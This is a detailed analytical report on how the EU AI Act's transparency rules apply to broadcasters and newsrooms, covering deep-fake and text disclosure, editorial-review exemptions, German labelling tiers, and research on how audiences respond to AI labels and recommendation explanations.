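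Deployers must disclose deep fakes. The Act defines these as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. An invented presenter with a realistic face and voice can therefore be a deep fake, as can a replica of a dead poet, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. Removing background noise from an interview does not create a deep fake if the words and the way of speaking stay the same.

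A broadcaster's intentions do not affect its duty to disclose a deep fake. If the deep fake belongs to an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the broadcaster may disclose it more discreetly, so as not to spoil the work. News reporting cannot use this lighter rule, and an item that is both informative and creative must meet the ordinary standard.

The duty for text is narrower, covering only text that AI has generated or altered and that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the courts. The European Commission's *Article 50* exempts text that "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption does not apply to images, audio or video.

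Where the duty applies, people must be able to see or hear the notice clearly by the time they first encounter the material. A watermark that only software can read isn't enough. If a broadcaster can foresee that people will miss the beginning of a programme, it should repeat the notice later where possible. Repeating the notice addresses the problem in Kraków, where a listener could tune in halfway through the Szymborska interview.

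A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, left these duties unchanged and only gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. A code of practice published in June is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a broadcaster that signs the code can use it to show compliance, while one that does not must show compliance another way and may face more requests for information. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

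### Four newsroom examples

| Example | Must the audience be told? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-drafted article that an editor has properly checked | No | A person reviewed it and the publisher answers for it |
| An automatic news summary that nobody has checked | Yes, if it informs the public on a matter of public interest | The exception does not apply |
| A presenter's cloned voice reading the news | Yes | It is a deep fake, even if an editor approved every word |
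| A home page ordered by AI | No | Ranking does not generate or alter the items |

The first exception applies even if AI wrote the whole article, but a newsroom can lose it by using AI again after the editor has signed off. If software rewrites an approved story for the app, for example, somebody must check the new version or the newsroom must label it. This matters for tools built into publishing systems, because the last person to read the story may not know that the software will change it again.

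One of the European Commission's examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. If nobody has checked the summary, it is not exempt from the disclosure rule, even though a person wrote the article. The Austrian broadcaster ORF applies the same reasoning to subtitles and translations in its *KI-Guidelines*, updated in July 2026. ORF lets AI subtitle live programmes without a prior check so that it can make more of its output accessible, but a notice that AI produced the subtitles must appear at least every five minutes.

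However, the rule does not cover a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it, because the Commission does not regard that text as published. Answers from ChatGPT or Gemini about a broadcaster's journalism therefore fall outside Article 50(4), and the answers that Swedish Radio's Nyhetssök gives its users probably do too. The chatbot's provider must still make clear that the user is dealing with AI, but this does not help a broadcaster whose work the answer misrepresents.

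The Commission's examples of deep fakes include cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news. A station in the EU could therefore no longer repeat the experiment by the Swiss station Couleur 3 without telling listeners from the start that the voices are cloned. ORF requires a spoken notice on radio and in podcasts, such as a statement that AI generated the voice listeners are about to hear.

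The result is least satisfactory for the home page, because Article 50(4) covers content but not its selection. If the page also carried unchecked AI-written teasers on political stories, the broadcaster would have to label the teasers but would not have to disclose how the stories were ordered.

The disclosure rule has another gap, for AI content that a newsroom finds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a broadcaster is not a deployer if it only transmits AI content that somebody else made and has no authority over the AI system. Article 50(4) would therefore probably not have required ZDF to label the clip that its correspondent had apparently found online, although ZDF's own rules did.

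### Three tiers in Germany

ARD, ZDF and VAUNET, the association of private broadcasters, published joint guidelines for applying the new rule on 3 December 2026, four months after it took effect. Their aim, according to ZDF's *Öffentlich-rechtliche und private Medien stellen gemeinsame Leitlinien für KI-Kennzeichnung vor* (2026), is that people can recognise when AI has generated or substantially changed something that could be mistaken for reality. La Rocco, in *KI-Kennzeichnung* (2026), describes three tiers:

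1. **No label.** AI mainly helped with preparation or support, made only minor changes, or produced something that nobody would wrongly take for real. Text on matters of public interest also belongs here if editors have checked it and take responsibility for it.
2. **A general notice.** AI generated or altered an image, sound or video that could seem real, but without significantly affecting the content. This tier also covers AI material in obviously artistic, satirical or fictional programmes, provided people would not confuse it with reality.
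3. **A label on the item.** The image, sound or video could pass as real and is not part of such a programme. Unchecked AI text on matters of public interest needs a direct label too.

The checked article in the table above therefore belongs in the first tier, and the unchecked summary and cloned newsreader belong in the third. A cartoonish AI politician in a satirical show would fit the second. The home page has no obvious place because the model classifies media content by how it might deceive, and the page's ranking does not depict anything.

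The broadcasters decided against labelling every use of AI. They argue that labels would lose their meaning if they appeared even where AI made little difference. A viewer who saw the same label on a colour-corrected interview and an AI-generated street scene would learn little from it.

The second tier, the general notice, is harder to defend. According to La Rocco, it can appear in the opening or closing credits, in a presenter's introduction or sign-off, in the legal information about the publisher, or on a web page about transparency. ORF tells its staff that, under the same EU article, a notice only at the end of a programme is not enough. The European Commission also rejects notices that people can easily overlook, such as those buried in terms of use.

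The German approach is lawful if the second tier contains only material that isn't legally a deep fake, such as a shot whose background AI has tidied without changing what viewers believe about the scene. But the Commission counts a replica of a dead actor in a film as a deep fake, even though viewers know the film is fiction. The lighter regime allows a discreet notice, but not one that appears after the replica has left the screen, so a broadcaster that relied on the closing credits would be taking a legal risk.

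The guidelines set a minimum that each organisation applies itself. Broadcasters can label more than this, and their stricter internal rules remain in force. This suits organisations as different as a public news service and a commercial entertainment channel, but two of them may treat the same clip differently. Viewers may also see different symbols. In *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht*, Rudl (2026) reports that the EU has proposed icons but not made them compulsory. Raphael Fischer, a researcher at TU Dortmund, told him that people should not have to learn a new labelling system for every platform.

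### The case for exempting checked text

The argument for the editorial exception is that readers need someone to answer for a text more than they need to know which software helped write it. If a newspaper misreports a court case, the defendant has the same grievance whether a reporter or a language model made the mistake. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) describes the rule as a question about how journalism is run, not about technology, because the duty to disclose depends on how a newsroom organises oversight and responsibility.

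The exception also gives publishers a reason to check AI-written texts. A newsroom that wants to avoid labels has to assign a qualified person to each text, which costs more than adding a line saying that AI wrote it. Without the exception, a publisher would have to print the same notice on a carefully checked story as on one nobody had read, and readers could not tell the two apart.

Labels can also mislead. Fischer said that labels show whether AI was involved, but not whether the result is correct or fair. ORF warns its staff that disclosure can make people distrust good work without reason, but also that a missing label can look like concealment. How audiences respond to labels is a separate, empirical question.

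The weakness of this case is that readers never learn that the exception applied. An unlabelled article might be entirely human work, AI text that an editor spent an hour checking, or AI text that someone approved without reading. Only the last breaks the rule, and readers can't tell it from the other two. The exception therefore makes readers rely on the publisher's assurance instead of their own judgement, and the publisher doesn't have to state that assurance.

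### What an editor has to do

In the European Commission's guidelines, human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of a text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority. A spell-check is not enough, nor is an automated review, a written editorial policy or a quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content.

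These standards are demanding for routine work. An editor who approves 40 AI summaries in an hour has 90 seconds for each. She may have time to compare a three-line summary with a short article, but she could hardly check the facts of a new story about hospital funding. If her employer sets such a pace, it may lose the exception for some texts without anyone deciding to break the law.

But the Commission also says that media organisations may rely on their existing editorial processes and standards. This is reasonable if those processes already involve real checking. Many newsrooms, however, have not said what their checks consist of. Horn (2026), in *„Ein Prinzip, das beruhigt“*, compared the AI rules of German media organisations and found that nearly all the organisations promise human oversight in almost the same words but don't explain who checks what, when and on what basis. The two-page,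 six-point AI code that ARD, ZDF, Deutschlandradio and Deutsche Welle jointly agreed in January 2026 doesn't explain this either.

The news agency dpa has gone further in an internal guide that Horn obtained. The person responsible for the original text must also check the AI version, and the guide illustrates the steps with an example. That person knows the story, so she is well placed to notice a missing qualification, but she may also read what she expects to see. This is one reason newsrooms have traditionally had a second person approve each text.

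Horn worries that this second check could disappear. An editor can ask a reporter where a claim came from and whether the other side has replied. A language model will also answer these questions, but its answers are generated text, not memories of an investigation. He also points out that better systems can lead to worse oversight, because people closely watch a model that gets every third sentence wrong, but their attention drifts when it confuses a name only once a fortnight.

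Horn cites Upday, an AI news portal from the publisher Axel Springer, as a warning. He says it copies other media without naming them, distorts details and takes quotations out of context, although the company says 30 employees look after it. The number of people assigned to a service is evidently a poor guide to what they check.

### Who can verify the check

The newsroom can establish whether a review took place if it kept a record. A useful record would show who checked the text, when, and what they changed or confirmed. ORF already requires similar records for AI material in its video and audio archive. Staff must record where the material begins and ends, what AI changed, and which model or application they used, even if the broadcast needed no label. ORF's records are meant to make reuse safer, but a record like this would also help a supervisor.

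National market surveillance authorities, which enforce most of the AI Act, are the main verifiers outside the newsroom. They can open a case on their own initiative or after a complaint, and can ask a deployer about its labelling. Public broadcasters have reason to care which authority gets this power, because a body that examines how editors approve stories comes close to supervising journalism. In June 2025, the German states proposed their own rules for supervising the Act's media provisions. A paper from the Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, the office of that state's premier, quotes VAUNET's support for giving the state media authorities responsibility for much of Article 50. Those authorities supervise private broadcasters, while ARD's members and ZDF answer to their own councils.

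Readers can verify very little. Under the Commission's guidelines, publishers should make the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find. Readers can use these to ask whether AI drafted a story and who checked it, but Article 50 does not entitle them to an answer. They also have no particular reason to ask, since an exempt text carries no sign that AI was involved.

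The exception works if publishers can prove their reviews to an independent authority, and is open to abuse if they cannot.

### Complaints and explanations

Anyone with grounds to think that a broadcaster has broken Article 50 can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the Act. This includes a viewer who recognises an unlabelled synthetic voice and a journalist who knows that her newsroom's "review" is a single click. The journalist is much more likely to have the evidence. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, which should make it safer for her to come forward.

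The Act also protects journalists from unfair blame for missing labels. Employees who use AI under their organisation's instructions and control are not deployers, so the broadcaster has the duty to label and is liable for any fine. It can still discipline employees under its own rules.

A complaint under Article 85 concerns the missing disclosure. If the summary was also wrong or unfair, the viewer has to complain through the broadcaster's ordinary procedure, for example to ZDF's Television Council. A correctly labelled summary may satisfy Article 50 and still be inaccurate.

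Article 86 of the AI Act contains a right to an explanation, but it is of little use to audiences or newsroom staff. It covers certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, typically in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. A viewer cannot use it to find out why a summary left out a fact or why a story came first. A journalist might have a claim if her employer used a high-risk system to evaluate her performance and based a serious decision about her on the result, but not if she wanted to know why a drafting tool produced a particular angle.

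EU law on recommender systems also largely excludes broadcasters' own services. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the very largest must offer at least one option that does not use profiling. These duties apply to services that host material supplied by users. They generally do not cover a broadcaster's streaming service or news app, which mostly offers programmes and articles the broadcaster has selected. A viewer may therefore have a stronger legal right to information about recommendations when she watches a ZDF clip on YouTube than on ZDF's own site.

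Data protection law fills part of the gap. A user with an account can ask which personal data the broadcaster holds about her and can object to some uses of it. But the special rules on automated decisions apply only if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and an ordinary list of programmes is unlikely to have them. National broadcasting law may add further duties.

### The BBC's position

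The UK has left the EU and has no direct counterpart to Article 50(4), but the rule still applies to some of the BBC's output. The European Commission applies it to deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will receive the AI's output. The BBC's AI translations for readers in Poland, Hungary and Romania clearly meet this test. These translations need no label as long as a journalist properly reviews each one, but an AI-generated voice in a news report for the same audiences would need one even if the BBC had checked it carefully.

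In the UK, the BBC discloses its use of AI mainly under its own editorial rules, which can lead to more disclosure than EU law requires. The BBC has put its "How we used AI" notice on material that journalists review, whereas a German broadcaster could publish a properly checked summary without a notice. But a British reader who thinks the BBC should have disclosed its use of AI cannot take an Article 50 complaint to a British authority. The reader must complain to the BBC first, and can then go to Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, if the matter falls within its remit.

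## What labels, explanations and controls do for audiences

The EU's disclosure rule and the broadcasters' labelling policies are based on the idea that people are better off knowing when AI is involved in their news. A label could help a reader notice that AI was used, understand what it did, or object to the result. But most experiments on labels have measured whether people trust the labelled article less.

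### What audiences ask for

People generally say they want to know about the use of AI in news. Brin cites a six-country survey in which a large majority expected some form of disclosure but disagreed about which uses need it.

For *Public accountability and regulatory expectations for AI in journalism*, Morosoli, Naudts and colleagues (2025) held three focus groups in the summer of 2024 with 21 Dutch citizens, aged 24 to 63 and from a range of educational backgrounds. The participants looked at AI-generated news and discussed what they would want to know about it and who should answer for mistakes.

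Participants wanted news organisations to name the sources behind an AI-written text and to have a person check it. They also wanted the same rules for everyone, and some suggested fines for breaking them. One participant proposed replacing the label "generated by AI" with an "AI seal of approval" to show that an item complied with those rules. Another pointed out that fake logos already mislead people.

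Much of this concerns accountability more than knowledge of AI. A seal would spare readers from judging the technology themselves, but they would have to rely on whoever awarded it. Participants also wanted someone to complain to when something was wrong, which neither a seal nor a label provides on its own.

Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency is More Than a Label*, used the same discussions to study what people wanted from a label. Participants suggested contrasting colours, a position at the top of the article, and different wording for text that AI had written and text it had only helped with. They wanted more explanation for political news than for an article about volleyball. Some thought that using AI to correct grammar might not need a label.

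The examples probably made the participants more suspicious. The researchers took them from websites that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had flagged as AI-generated news sites. One was a story about Ukraine's president buying a yacht with American aid money. People who have just seen such a story may want stricter rules than people who have read a checked summary on a public broadcaster's site.

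### Whether people notice the label

Readers may not notice AI labels. One Dutch participant doubted that readers would spot a tiny extra logo beside a row of social media icons. Cools and colleagues connect this with "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring parts of a page that look like advertisements or routine notices.

Experiments suggest that readers can miss AI disclosures. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues told 40 people in a laboratory to read the disclosure before each article. Six later said they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. People scrolling through the news on a phone, without being told to look for a label, would probably miss it more often.

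In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Only some participants saw a credit or an AI label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from. Many may not have registered its origin, so the steady demand does not show that readers considered the AI image and found it acceptable.

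### A label on a page that looked like BBC News

The best evidence on how the British public responds to AI labels comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025). In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt surveyed 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses through a standing survey panel. Many label experiments instead use volunteers from online panels, who may differ from the public in ways that are hard to correct for.

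In an experiment, all participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to all citizens, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. This label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It made no detectable difference to support for the policy or to general worry about online misinformation.

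Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news before they read the article. Judging by the published averages, the label lowered perceived accuracy less in this group, by roughly 0.08 points compared with 0.24 among those who saw no explanation. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. AI has become far more familiar since 2024, so the same label might have a smaller effect today.

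The label's wording also matters. It attributed the whole report to ChatGPT and mentioned no editor, so it resembles a notice on an unchecked article more than the BBC's "How we used AI" notice on reviewed work.

### One line or a paragraph

Prajod and colleagues tested whether more detailed labels would help. They based their labels on those of news organisations such as the Mirror in Britain and DR, Denmark's public broadcaster. One group saw a single line, such as one saying that an article was "largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The other saw a paragraph that described what AI had done, confirmed that people had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

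Each person read 12 short articles in three sessions, the first without labels. They rated the articles for fairness, bias and accuracy, and could spend a token to see the source behind each one. After each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet. The results cover the 34 people who noticed the labels.

| | No label | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the articles (3 to 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
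| Trust in lifestyle articles only (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The single line did not reduce trust. The paragraph reduced trust in lifestyle articles but hardly changed trust in political ones, which is surprising because the Dutch focus groups were more concerned about AI in political news. The fall in subscriptions was statistically clear only when the paragraph disclosed heavy use of AI, and that result is based on 18 readers.

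Even so, 22 of the 34 preferred the paragraph. They liked knowing which tasks AI had done, that a person had approved the article, and where to report an error. Half said they would think better of an outlet that disclosed its use of AI. People's comments about transparency in an interview are evidently a poor predictor of whether they would subscribe.

The two labels differed in content as well as length. For lightly edited articles, the one-line label included only an extra layer of editing, while the paragraph-long label also included structuring the text and suggesting fact-checks. Readers of the longer label may have trusted the article less because AI seemed to have done more.

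It is also uncertain whether the labels caused the rise in source-checking. The unlabelled session always came first, and participants believed that their tokens were limited, so some may have saved tokens at the start and used them later regardless of the labels. More participants cited interest in the topic than trust as a reason for checking a source.

In a later paper, *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), Prajod argues that neither format achieves journalists' aim of building trust through transparency. The argument draws on an existing experiment with 34 readers, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

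### Labels on real stories

Readers of real news have mixed reactions as well. Trusting News, an American organisation that helps journalists earn trust, worked with ten newsrooms, including Swiss Info, the international service of Swiss public broadcasting. The newsrooms added their own AI notices to published stories and invited readers to take a survey. A journalist had reviewed the AI-assisted work in every case, and most of the notices included this information, according to Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*.

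Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* reports that 42 per cent of respondents were less likely to trust the story after seeing the AI disclosure, while 30 per cent were more likely to. Those who used AI more in their own lives responded more favourably. Younger people and those who already distrusted the news were more likely to report losing trust.

These percentages are weaker evidence of a label's effect than the experiments. Readers chose whether to answer, and the survey asked them to judge how the notice had changed their own trust, which people may not do accurately. But the stories and newsrooms were real, and respondents said they wanted to know more about how and why journalists had used AI, and about human oversight. Most notices already mentioned a review, so simply telling readers that somebody checked the story may not be enough.

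### Why a label can lower trust in accurate work

*Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) reports that earlier research found mostly negative effects from disclosing AI use. These effects are usually small and depend on what people are asked to judge. In a pooled analysis of earlier studies cited in CNTI's *Briefing #1* (2025), people found AI-labelled content slightly less credible but just as readable, accurate and fair.

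One explanation is that readers take "AI" to mean that no person was involved. Prajod and colleagues describe an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true and whether a person or AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi thought this was because participants assumed AI had produced everything without supervision. CNTI reports that audiences tend to overestimate how independently AI works in newsrooms, and often misread bylines that mention both a staff writer and an AI tool.

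An AI label can also affect how people see a careful newsroom's work, even when the article is accurate, because it reminds them of other AI content with a bad reputation. One Dutch participant associated AI news with false celebrity stories on Instagram and said they would not read such an item.

A label also gives readers a reason to doubt an article but may not help them resolve that doubt. Felix Simon and Benjamin Toff found that American readers trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, although they did not judge them to be less accurate or fair. Simon writes in CNTI's *Helping the Public Navigate the Role of AI in News* that the effect was small and that listing the sources used to generate the article largely removed it. The Dutch focus groups had also asked for sources. When AI summarises a broadcaster's own report, the broadcaster could easily provide the source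 by linking to that report.

### When lower trust is warranted

When a label lowers trust in an article, that is a bad result only if the article deserved more trust. Suppose a broadcaster publishes 100 AI summaries that editors have checked, two of which contain errors, and 100 unchecked summaries, 15 of which contain errors. A label that makes readers more careful with the unchecked summaries is useful, even if it lowers the broadcaster's average trust score. If the label makes readers equally wary of both groups, it reduces their confidence in accurate summaries without helping them avoid inaccurate ones.

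Researchers have to vary the accuracy of the articles as well as the labels to find out which of these happens. Wang and colleagues and Prajod and colleagues did not vary accuracy, so they could show that trust fell but not whether it should have. Altay and Gilardi included true and false headlines, and the label made people doubt both. This suggests that a plain AI label does little to help readers tell good work from bad.

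That supports better labels, but it does not justify hiding the use of AI, because trust that depends on readers not knowing how an article was made is fragile. Cools and colleagues cite research in which many people felt manipulated if nobody told them about the use of AI in the news.

Simon questions the common belief that more transparency will always build trust, and asks why the public needs to assess AI's role, for which uses and when. These questions are useful because the answers differ between uses. A reader gains little from learning that AI checked the spelling, but if she learns that nobody checked an AI summary of a court judgment, she knows to read the judgment or a fuller report before relying on it.

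### How the Financial Times decides what to disclose

Publishers have their own reasons to worry about losing trust. In *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (2025), Lohn and Simon examine how the Financial Times (FT), a commercial newspaper that relies on subscriptions, decides what to tell its readers. They interviewed 12 senior managers and specialists between May and July 2025 and studied internal documents. Liz Lohn was the FT's product director for AI at the time, which gave her unusual access but also made her a colleague of the people she interviewed.

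They identify nine influences on the FT's disclosure of AI use. Four concern the use itself: the kind of task, how much people oversee the AI, how new the system is, and the risk of error or harm. The other five are legal and suppliers' requirements, what other publishers do, readers' expectations, commercial costs, and the space available on the page.

Some labels have little to do with informing readers. Google Translate's terms, for example, required a particular logo at the start of a translation and a paragraph in capital letters at the end. One manager thought small print about AI models would clutter the page and become less helpful as readers grew used to AI.

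The FT's general rule is that disclosure should become more prominent as AI acts more independently. Ask FT, a chatbot that answers questions from the newspaper's archive, therefore has a stronger warning than the bullet-point summaries on articles, because no editor checks its answers. However, Lohn and Simon describe the summaries as reviewed by journalists in one place and as unreviewed in a footnote. The FT was removing human review from one feature at about that time, which may explain the difference. If a detailed study can leave this unclear, a small icon is unlikely to tell readers whether a journalist has reviewed a summary.

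Lohn and Simon use the term "transparency backfire" for the risk that disclosure will make audiences distrust what they read. One manager described a tension between the ethical duty to disclose the use of AI and the danger of undermining trust in the brand. In user tests, a few people saw AI tools on a page and assumed that AI had written the article.

"Backfire" fits that misunderstanding, which the FT could reduce with clearer wording or design. It fits less well when a reader correctly learns that nobody checked a summary and so trusts it less. A publisher that treats both as backfire has a reason to disclose less, even though the right response is sometimes to do more checking.

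The study covers a single newspaper and mostly reports managers' views, so it cannot show how often disclosure backfires or how public broadcasters make the same decisions. A public broadcaster does not lose a subscription when a label puts someone off, but its funding depends on public support, so it may also be tempted to judge a label by its effect on trust. Lohn and Simon recommend that publishers continuously measure how users interpret AI labels, which would be a better test.

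### Whether labels improve understanding

The experiments provide very little evidence about whether people understand what AI did. Wang and colleagues and Prajod and colleagues measured perceived accuracy, trust and behaviour, but did not test comprehension. CNTI says more research is needed on how transparency affects people's understanding of AI and of journalism.

Interviews in the laboratory study give some reason to doubt that audiences would read or understand the labels. One participant wondered what their mother would make of a notice that AI had added a final layer of editing. Others thought the one-line labels could be interpreted in different ways, but six people expected readers to skip the longer ones, and some compared them to cookie notices that everyone accepts without reading.

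Fifteen participants suggested a short label that readers could open for more detail. This would suit people who want to look further into subjects they care about, but Prajod and colleagues did not test it. CNTI suggests that journalists explain in the text which tool they used, what they used it for, and whether they stand by the result.

A broadcaster could test its labels cheaply by asking readers what AI had done to an article and whether a person had checked it. If most readers of an edited article said AI had written it unsupervised, the broadcaster would know the label had failed, even if trust had stayed the same.

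Trusting News' *People want journalists to teach them about AI* reports that audiences surveyed by newsrooms also want to learn about AI more generally, through practical explainers, step-by-step guides and real examples. Such lessons could make labels easier to interpret. The British experiment offers some support for this because even a short introduction to AI weakened the label's effect, but it did not test whether people understood the label better.

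### Explanations and controls for recommendations

None of these label experiments tested recommender systems. Some BBC staff doubted in 2023 that viewers wanted explanations of recommendations. A manager at the FT, however, told Lohn and Simon that users want to know why they are getting a recommendation, especially when it seems "bad" or "too good". The FT shows readers some of the factors behind its AI recommendations.

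These views can be reconciled. A viewer who gets a suitable comedy has no reason to ask why it was recommended, but the viewer who was offered a light-hearted programme about liposuction after a documentary on eating disorders did. Both accounts come from staff, but they suggest that an explanation should be easy to find when something goes wrong and need not be prominent otherwise.

An explanation such as "because you watched this documentary" gives a viewer a likely cause of a recommendation, but doesn't let her do anything about it. To change what she is recommended, she needs a control, such as a way to remove the documentary from her viewing history, hide a subject or switch personalisation off. These controls change only her own list, so the next person who watches the documentary may still get the same recommendation.

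Dutch citizens in an earlier study wanted both kinds of power. Morosoli and colleagues report that three options stood out: filtering AI news from other news, contesting AI-generated information, and reporting biased news provision. A filter is a personal control that would work only if publishers labelled everything AI had written. EU law does not require them to label text that an editor has properly checked, so a filter based on the compulsory labels would miss much AI-written news.

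Audiences can contest or report something only if somebody receives their complaint. YEP News, which uses the EBU's public service algorithm, gives readers a feedback form with each article, though their objections may not change the ranking.

The label experiments did not test this either. The paragraph in the laboratory study included an address for reporting errors, which participants saw as a step towards accountability. But the outlet was fictional, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone would have written to it or could have got an article corrected.

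### A few people who object for everyone else

Explanations can be worth a broadcaster's effort even if most viewers ignore them, because the few who read them can warn the rest, just as the few people who read a company's accounts can. Morosoli and colleagues argue that fuller information about training data, human checks and likely errors could help technically skilled citizens and interest groups scrutinise and contest AI, though it would not help everyone judge it.

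Something like this happened when ZDF broadcast the Sora clip. It was enough that a few viewers recognised the watermark and that ZDF came under public pressure to respond.

This works less well for recommendations, because each viewer sees a different list, so researchers or regulators would need data from many users. A "Why you're seeing this" notice is too brief to provide that data. The raw data in the BBC's planned fourth level of disclosure would be much more useful.

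Skilled critics also choose which problems to examine. They may study political bias closely and overlook poor AI subtitles that make the news hard to follow for deaf viewers, who would notice at once. A broadcaster that relied entirely on experts would miss such problems, so it also needs a simple way for ordinary users to report faults and someone with the authority to fix them.

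## Giving journalists a part in choosing, designing and overseeing AI

A complaint about an AI tool may reach an editor who did not choose the tool and cannot change it. Proposals to involve journalists more closely in AI can give them understanding, a voice or a veto. Understanding means knowing what a tool does and where it fails. A voice means that somebody with authority has to hear their objections. A veto means that they can stop a tool, or refuse to use it, even if a manager objects.

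### What Jones, Jones and Luger recommend

In the chapter that named the intelligibility-agency problem, Jones, Jones and Luger group their remedies under understanding, collaboration and oversight. Few of the measures would give staff a veto:

| Theme | Measure | What journalists gain |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Shared glossaries, and schemes that pair editorial staff with technologists | Understanding |
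| Understanding | A named AI specialist in a newsroom, and time off the rota to learn | Understanding, and a voice if the specialist passes on concerns |
| Collaboration | Workshops in which journalists test prototypes against their values | A voice |
| Collaboration | Routes to resist, reject or discontinue a tool | A veto, if staff can use the route without a manager's consent |
| Oversight | Logs of AI use and assessments of risk | Understanding |
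| Oversight | Clear chains of responsibility | A voice, because staff know whom to approach |

The glossary is useful because engineers and editors may use the same word differently. To an engineer, "confidence" may be a number that a model calculates, while an editor may take it to mean that somebody has checked the source. They can then leave a meeting wrongly believing they agreed about a tool.

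Most training in news organisations teaches staff to operate a new system, but Jones, Jones and Luger want journalists to learn enough to help design AI and argue for their profession's interests. The named specialist would also tell engineers what reporters know about news work, some of which engineers have never had to write down.

The route to refuse a tool could give staff the most power, but the chapter does not specify who could use it or who would decide. A broadcaster could, for example, suspend a tool when three news desks object to it, until the responsible editor has answered them in writing. Without such a rule, staff can only ask for a tool to be removed.

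The oversight measures are also meant to strengthen broadcasters in their dealings with technology companies. A broadcaster that has logged a model's failures can cite them in negotiations. Jones, Jones and Luger call such knowledge a first step and do not expect it to reverse the companies' dominance. BBC teams have tracked and assessed AI tools since 2022, but the work gets harder as Microsoft and Google add AI to products that staff already use.

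### Early cooperation between journalists and technologists

Broadcasters were trying to bring journalists and engineers together well before ChatGPT. For *A Question of Design*, a study of two London newsrooms, researchers observed and interviewed 11 journalists and editors and five technologists at the BBC between September 2019 and April 2020. They also interviewed six journalists at The Times.

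The journalists were generally willing to try AI that helped them, but the technologists struggled to fit it into newsroom routines. The study recommends close collaboration, tools that suit existing work, and new editorial roles in selecting and editing data. It focuses mainly on how to design AI that journalists will accept, which gives them more say in how a tool is designed than in whether the newsroom should have it.

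An American project shows that giving journalists a say can change an AI product. The Journalist's Resource's *AI in the newsroom* describes how the Associated Press news agency surveyed 192 news leaders about AI and then worked with five local newsrooms on problems the newsrooms had identified. One was Michigan Radio, a public station with an app that transcribed council meetings. Developers improved the transcripts and let reporters choose keywords to be alerted when a council discussed a subject they covered.

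Another tool wrote short stories from police logs. The developers made it leave out names, race and ethnicity to avoid shaming people who had been arrested but not convicted. This ethical judgement would apply to every story the tool wrote.

These newsrooms had a specific problem to solve, which probably made their requests easier to act on than general concerns about AI. They still questioned whether the tools saved much time, because people had to check the output.

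### The BBC workshops

The BBC workshops began with imagined futures rather than a planned tool. Design Informatics' *Building Public Value via Intelligible AI (PubVIA)* sets out the plan for a project that ran from October 2022 to March 2023. A University of Edinburgh team would hold six workshops for journalists and technologists, help BBC policy teams write guidelines, and work with BBC designers on teaching materials.

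Jones, Jones and Luger report nine workshops of one to two hours each over three years of research. Three were for BBC journalists, with six to ten people at each, so at most 30 journalists took part. The other six brought together people from the industry and universities to discuss subjects such as labour, law, inequality and generative AI. A separate workshop on the risks of generative AI also included news managers.

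In *Making news work* (Jones and Jones, 2024), participants helped create and illustrate plausible futures, then used them to examine what particular uses of AI would mean for their profession. Many of the journalists hoped AI would free them from repetitive tasks, but they also feared losing their jobs and thought AI might introduce errors or lack empathy.

Jones, Jones and Luger base their account of how some participants came to see their own influence differently on their own observation of workshops they helped to run. They give no before-and-after figures, so it is unclear how many people changed their minds or whether the change lasted once they were back at work.

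The project was action research, which aims to change a workplace as well as study it. *Action research at the BBC*, a January 2025 article about the project, found that most journalists were "users" of ready-made tools and "observers" of AI in their industry, with little part in directing it, as quoted in The Journalist's Resource. Bronwyn Jones, one of the researchers, said journalists valued the sessions as a break from the "hamster wheel" of production. They could attend only if newsroom leaders released them from their normal duties.

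The researchers produced a toolkit for running similar workshops and, in June 2023, a guide to the risks of generative AI for journalists and news leaders. But neither their chapter nor The Journalist's Resource describes a BBC tool or policy that changed because of what participants said. The BBC published principles for generative AI in October 2023 and had a fuller policy by early 2024. The research could have influenced these, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

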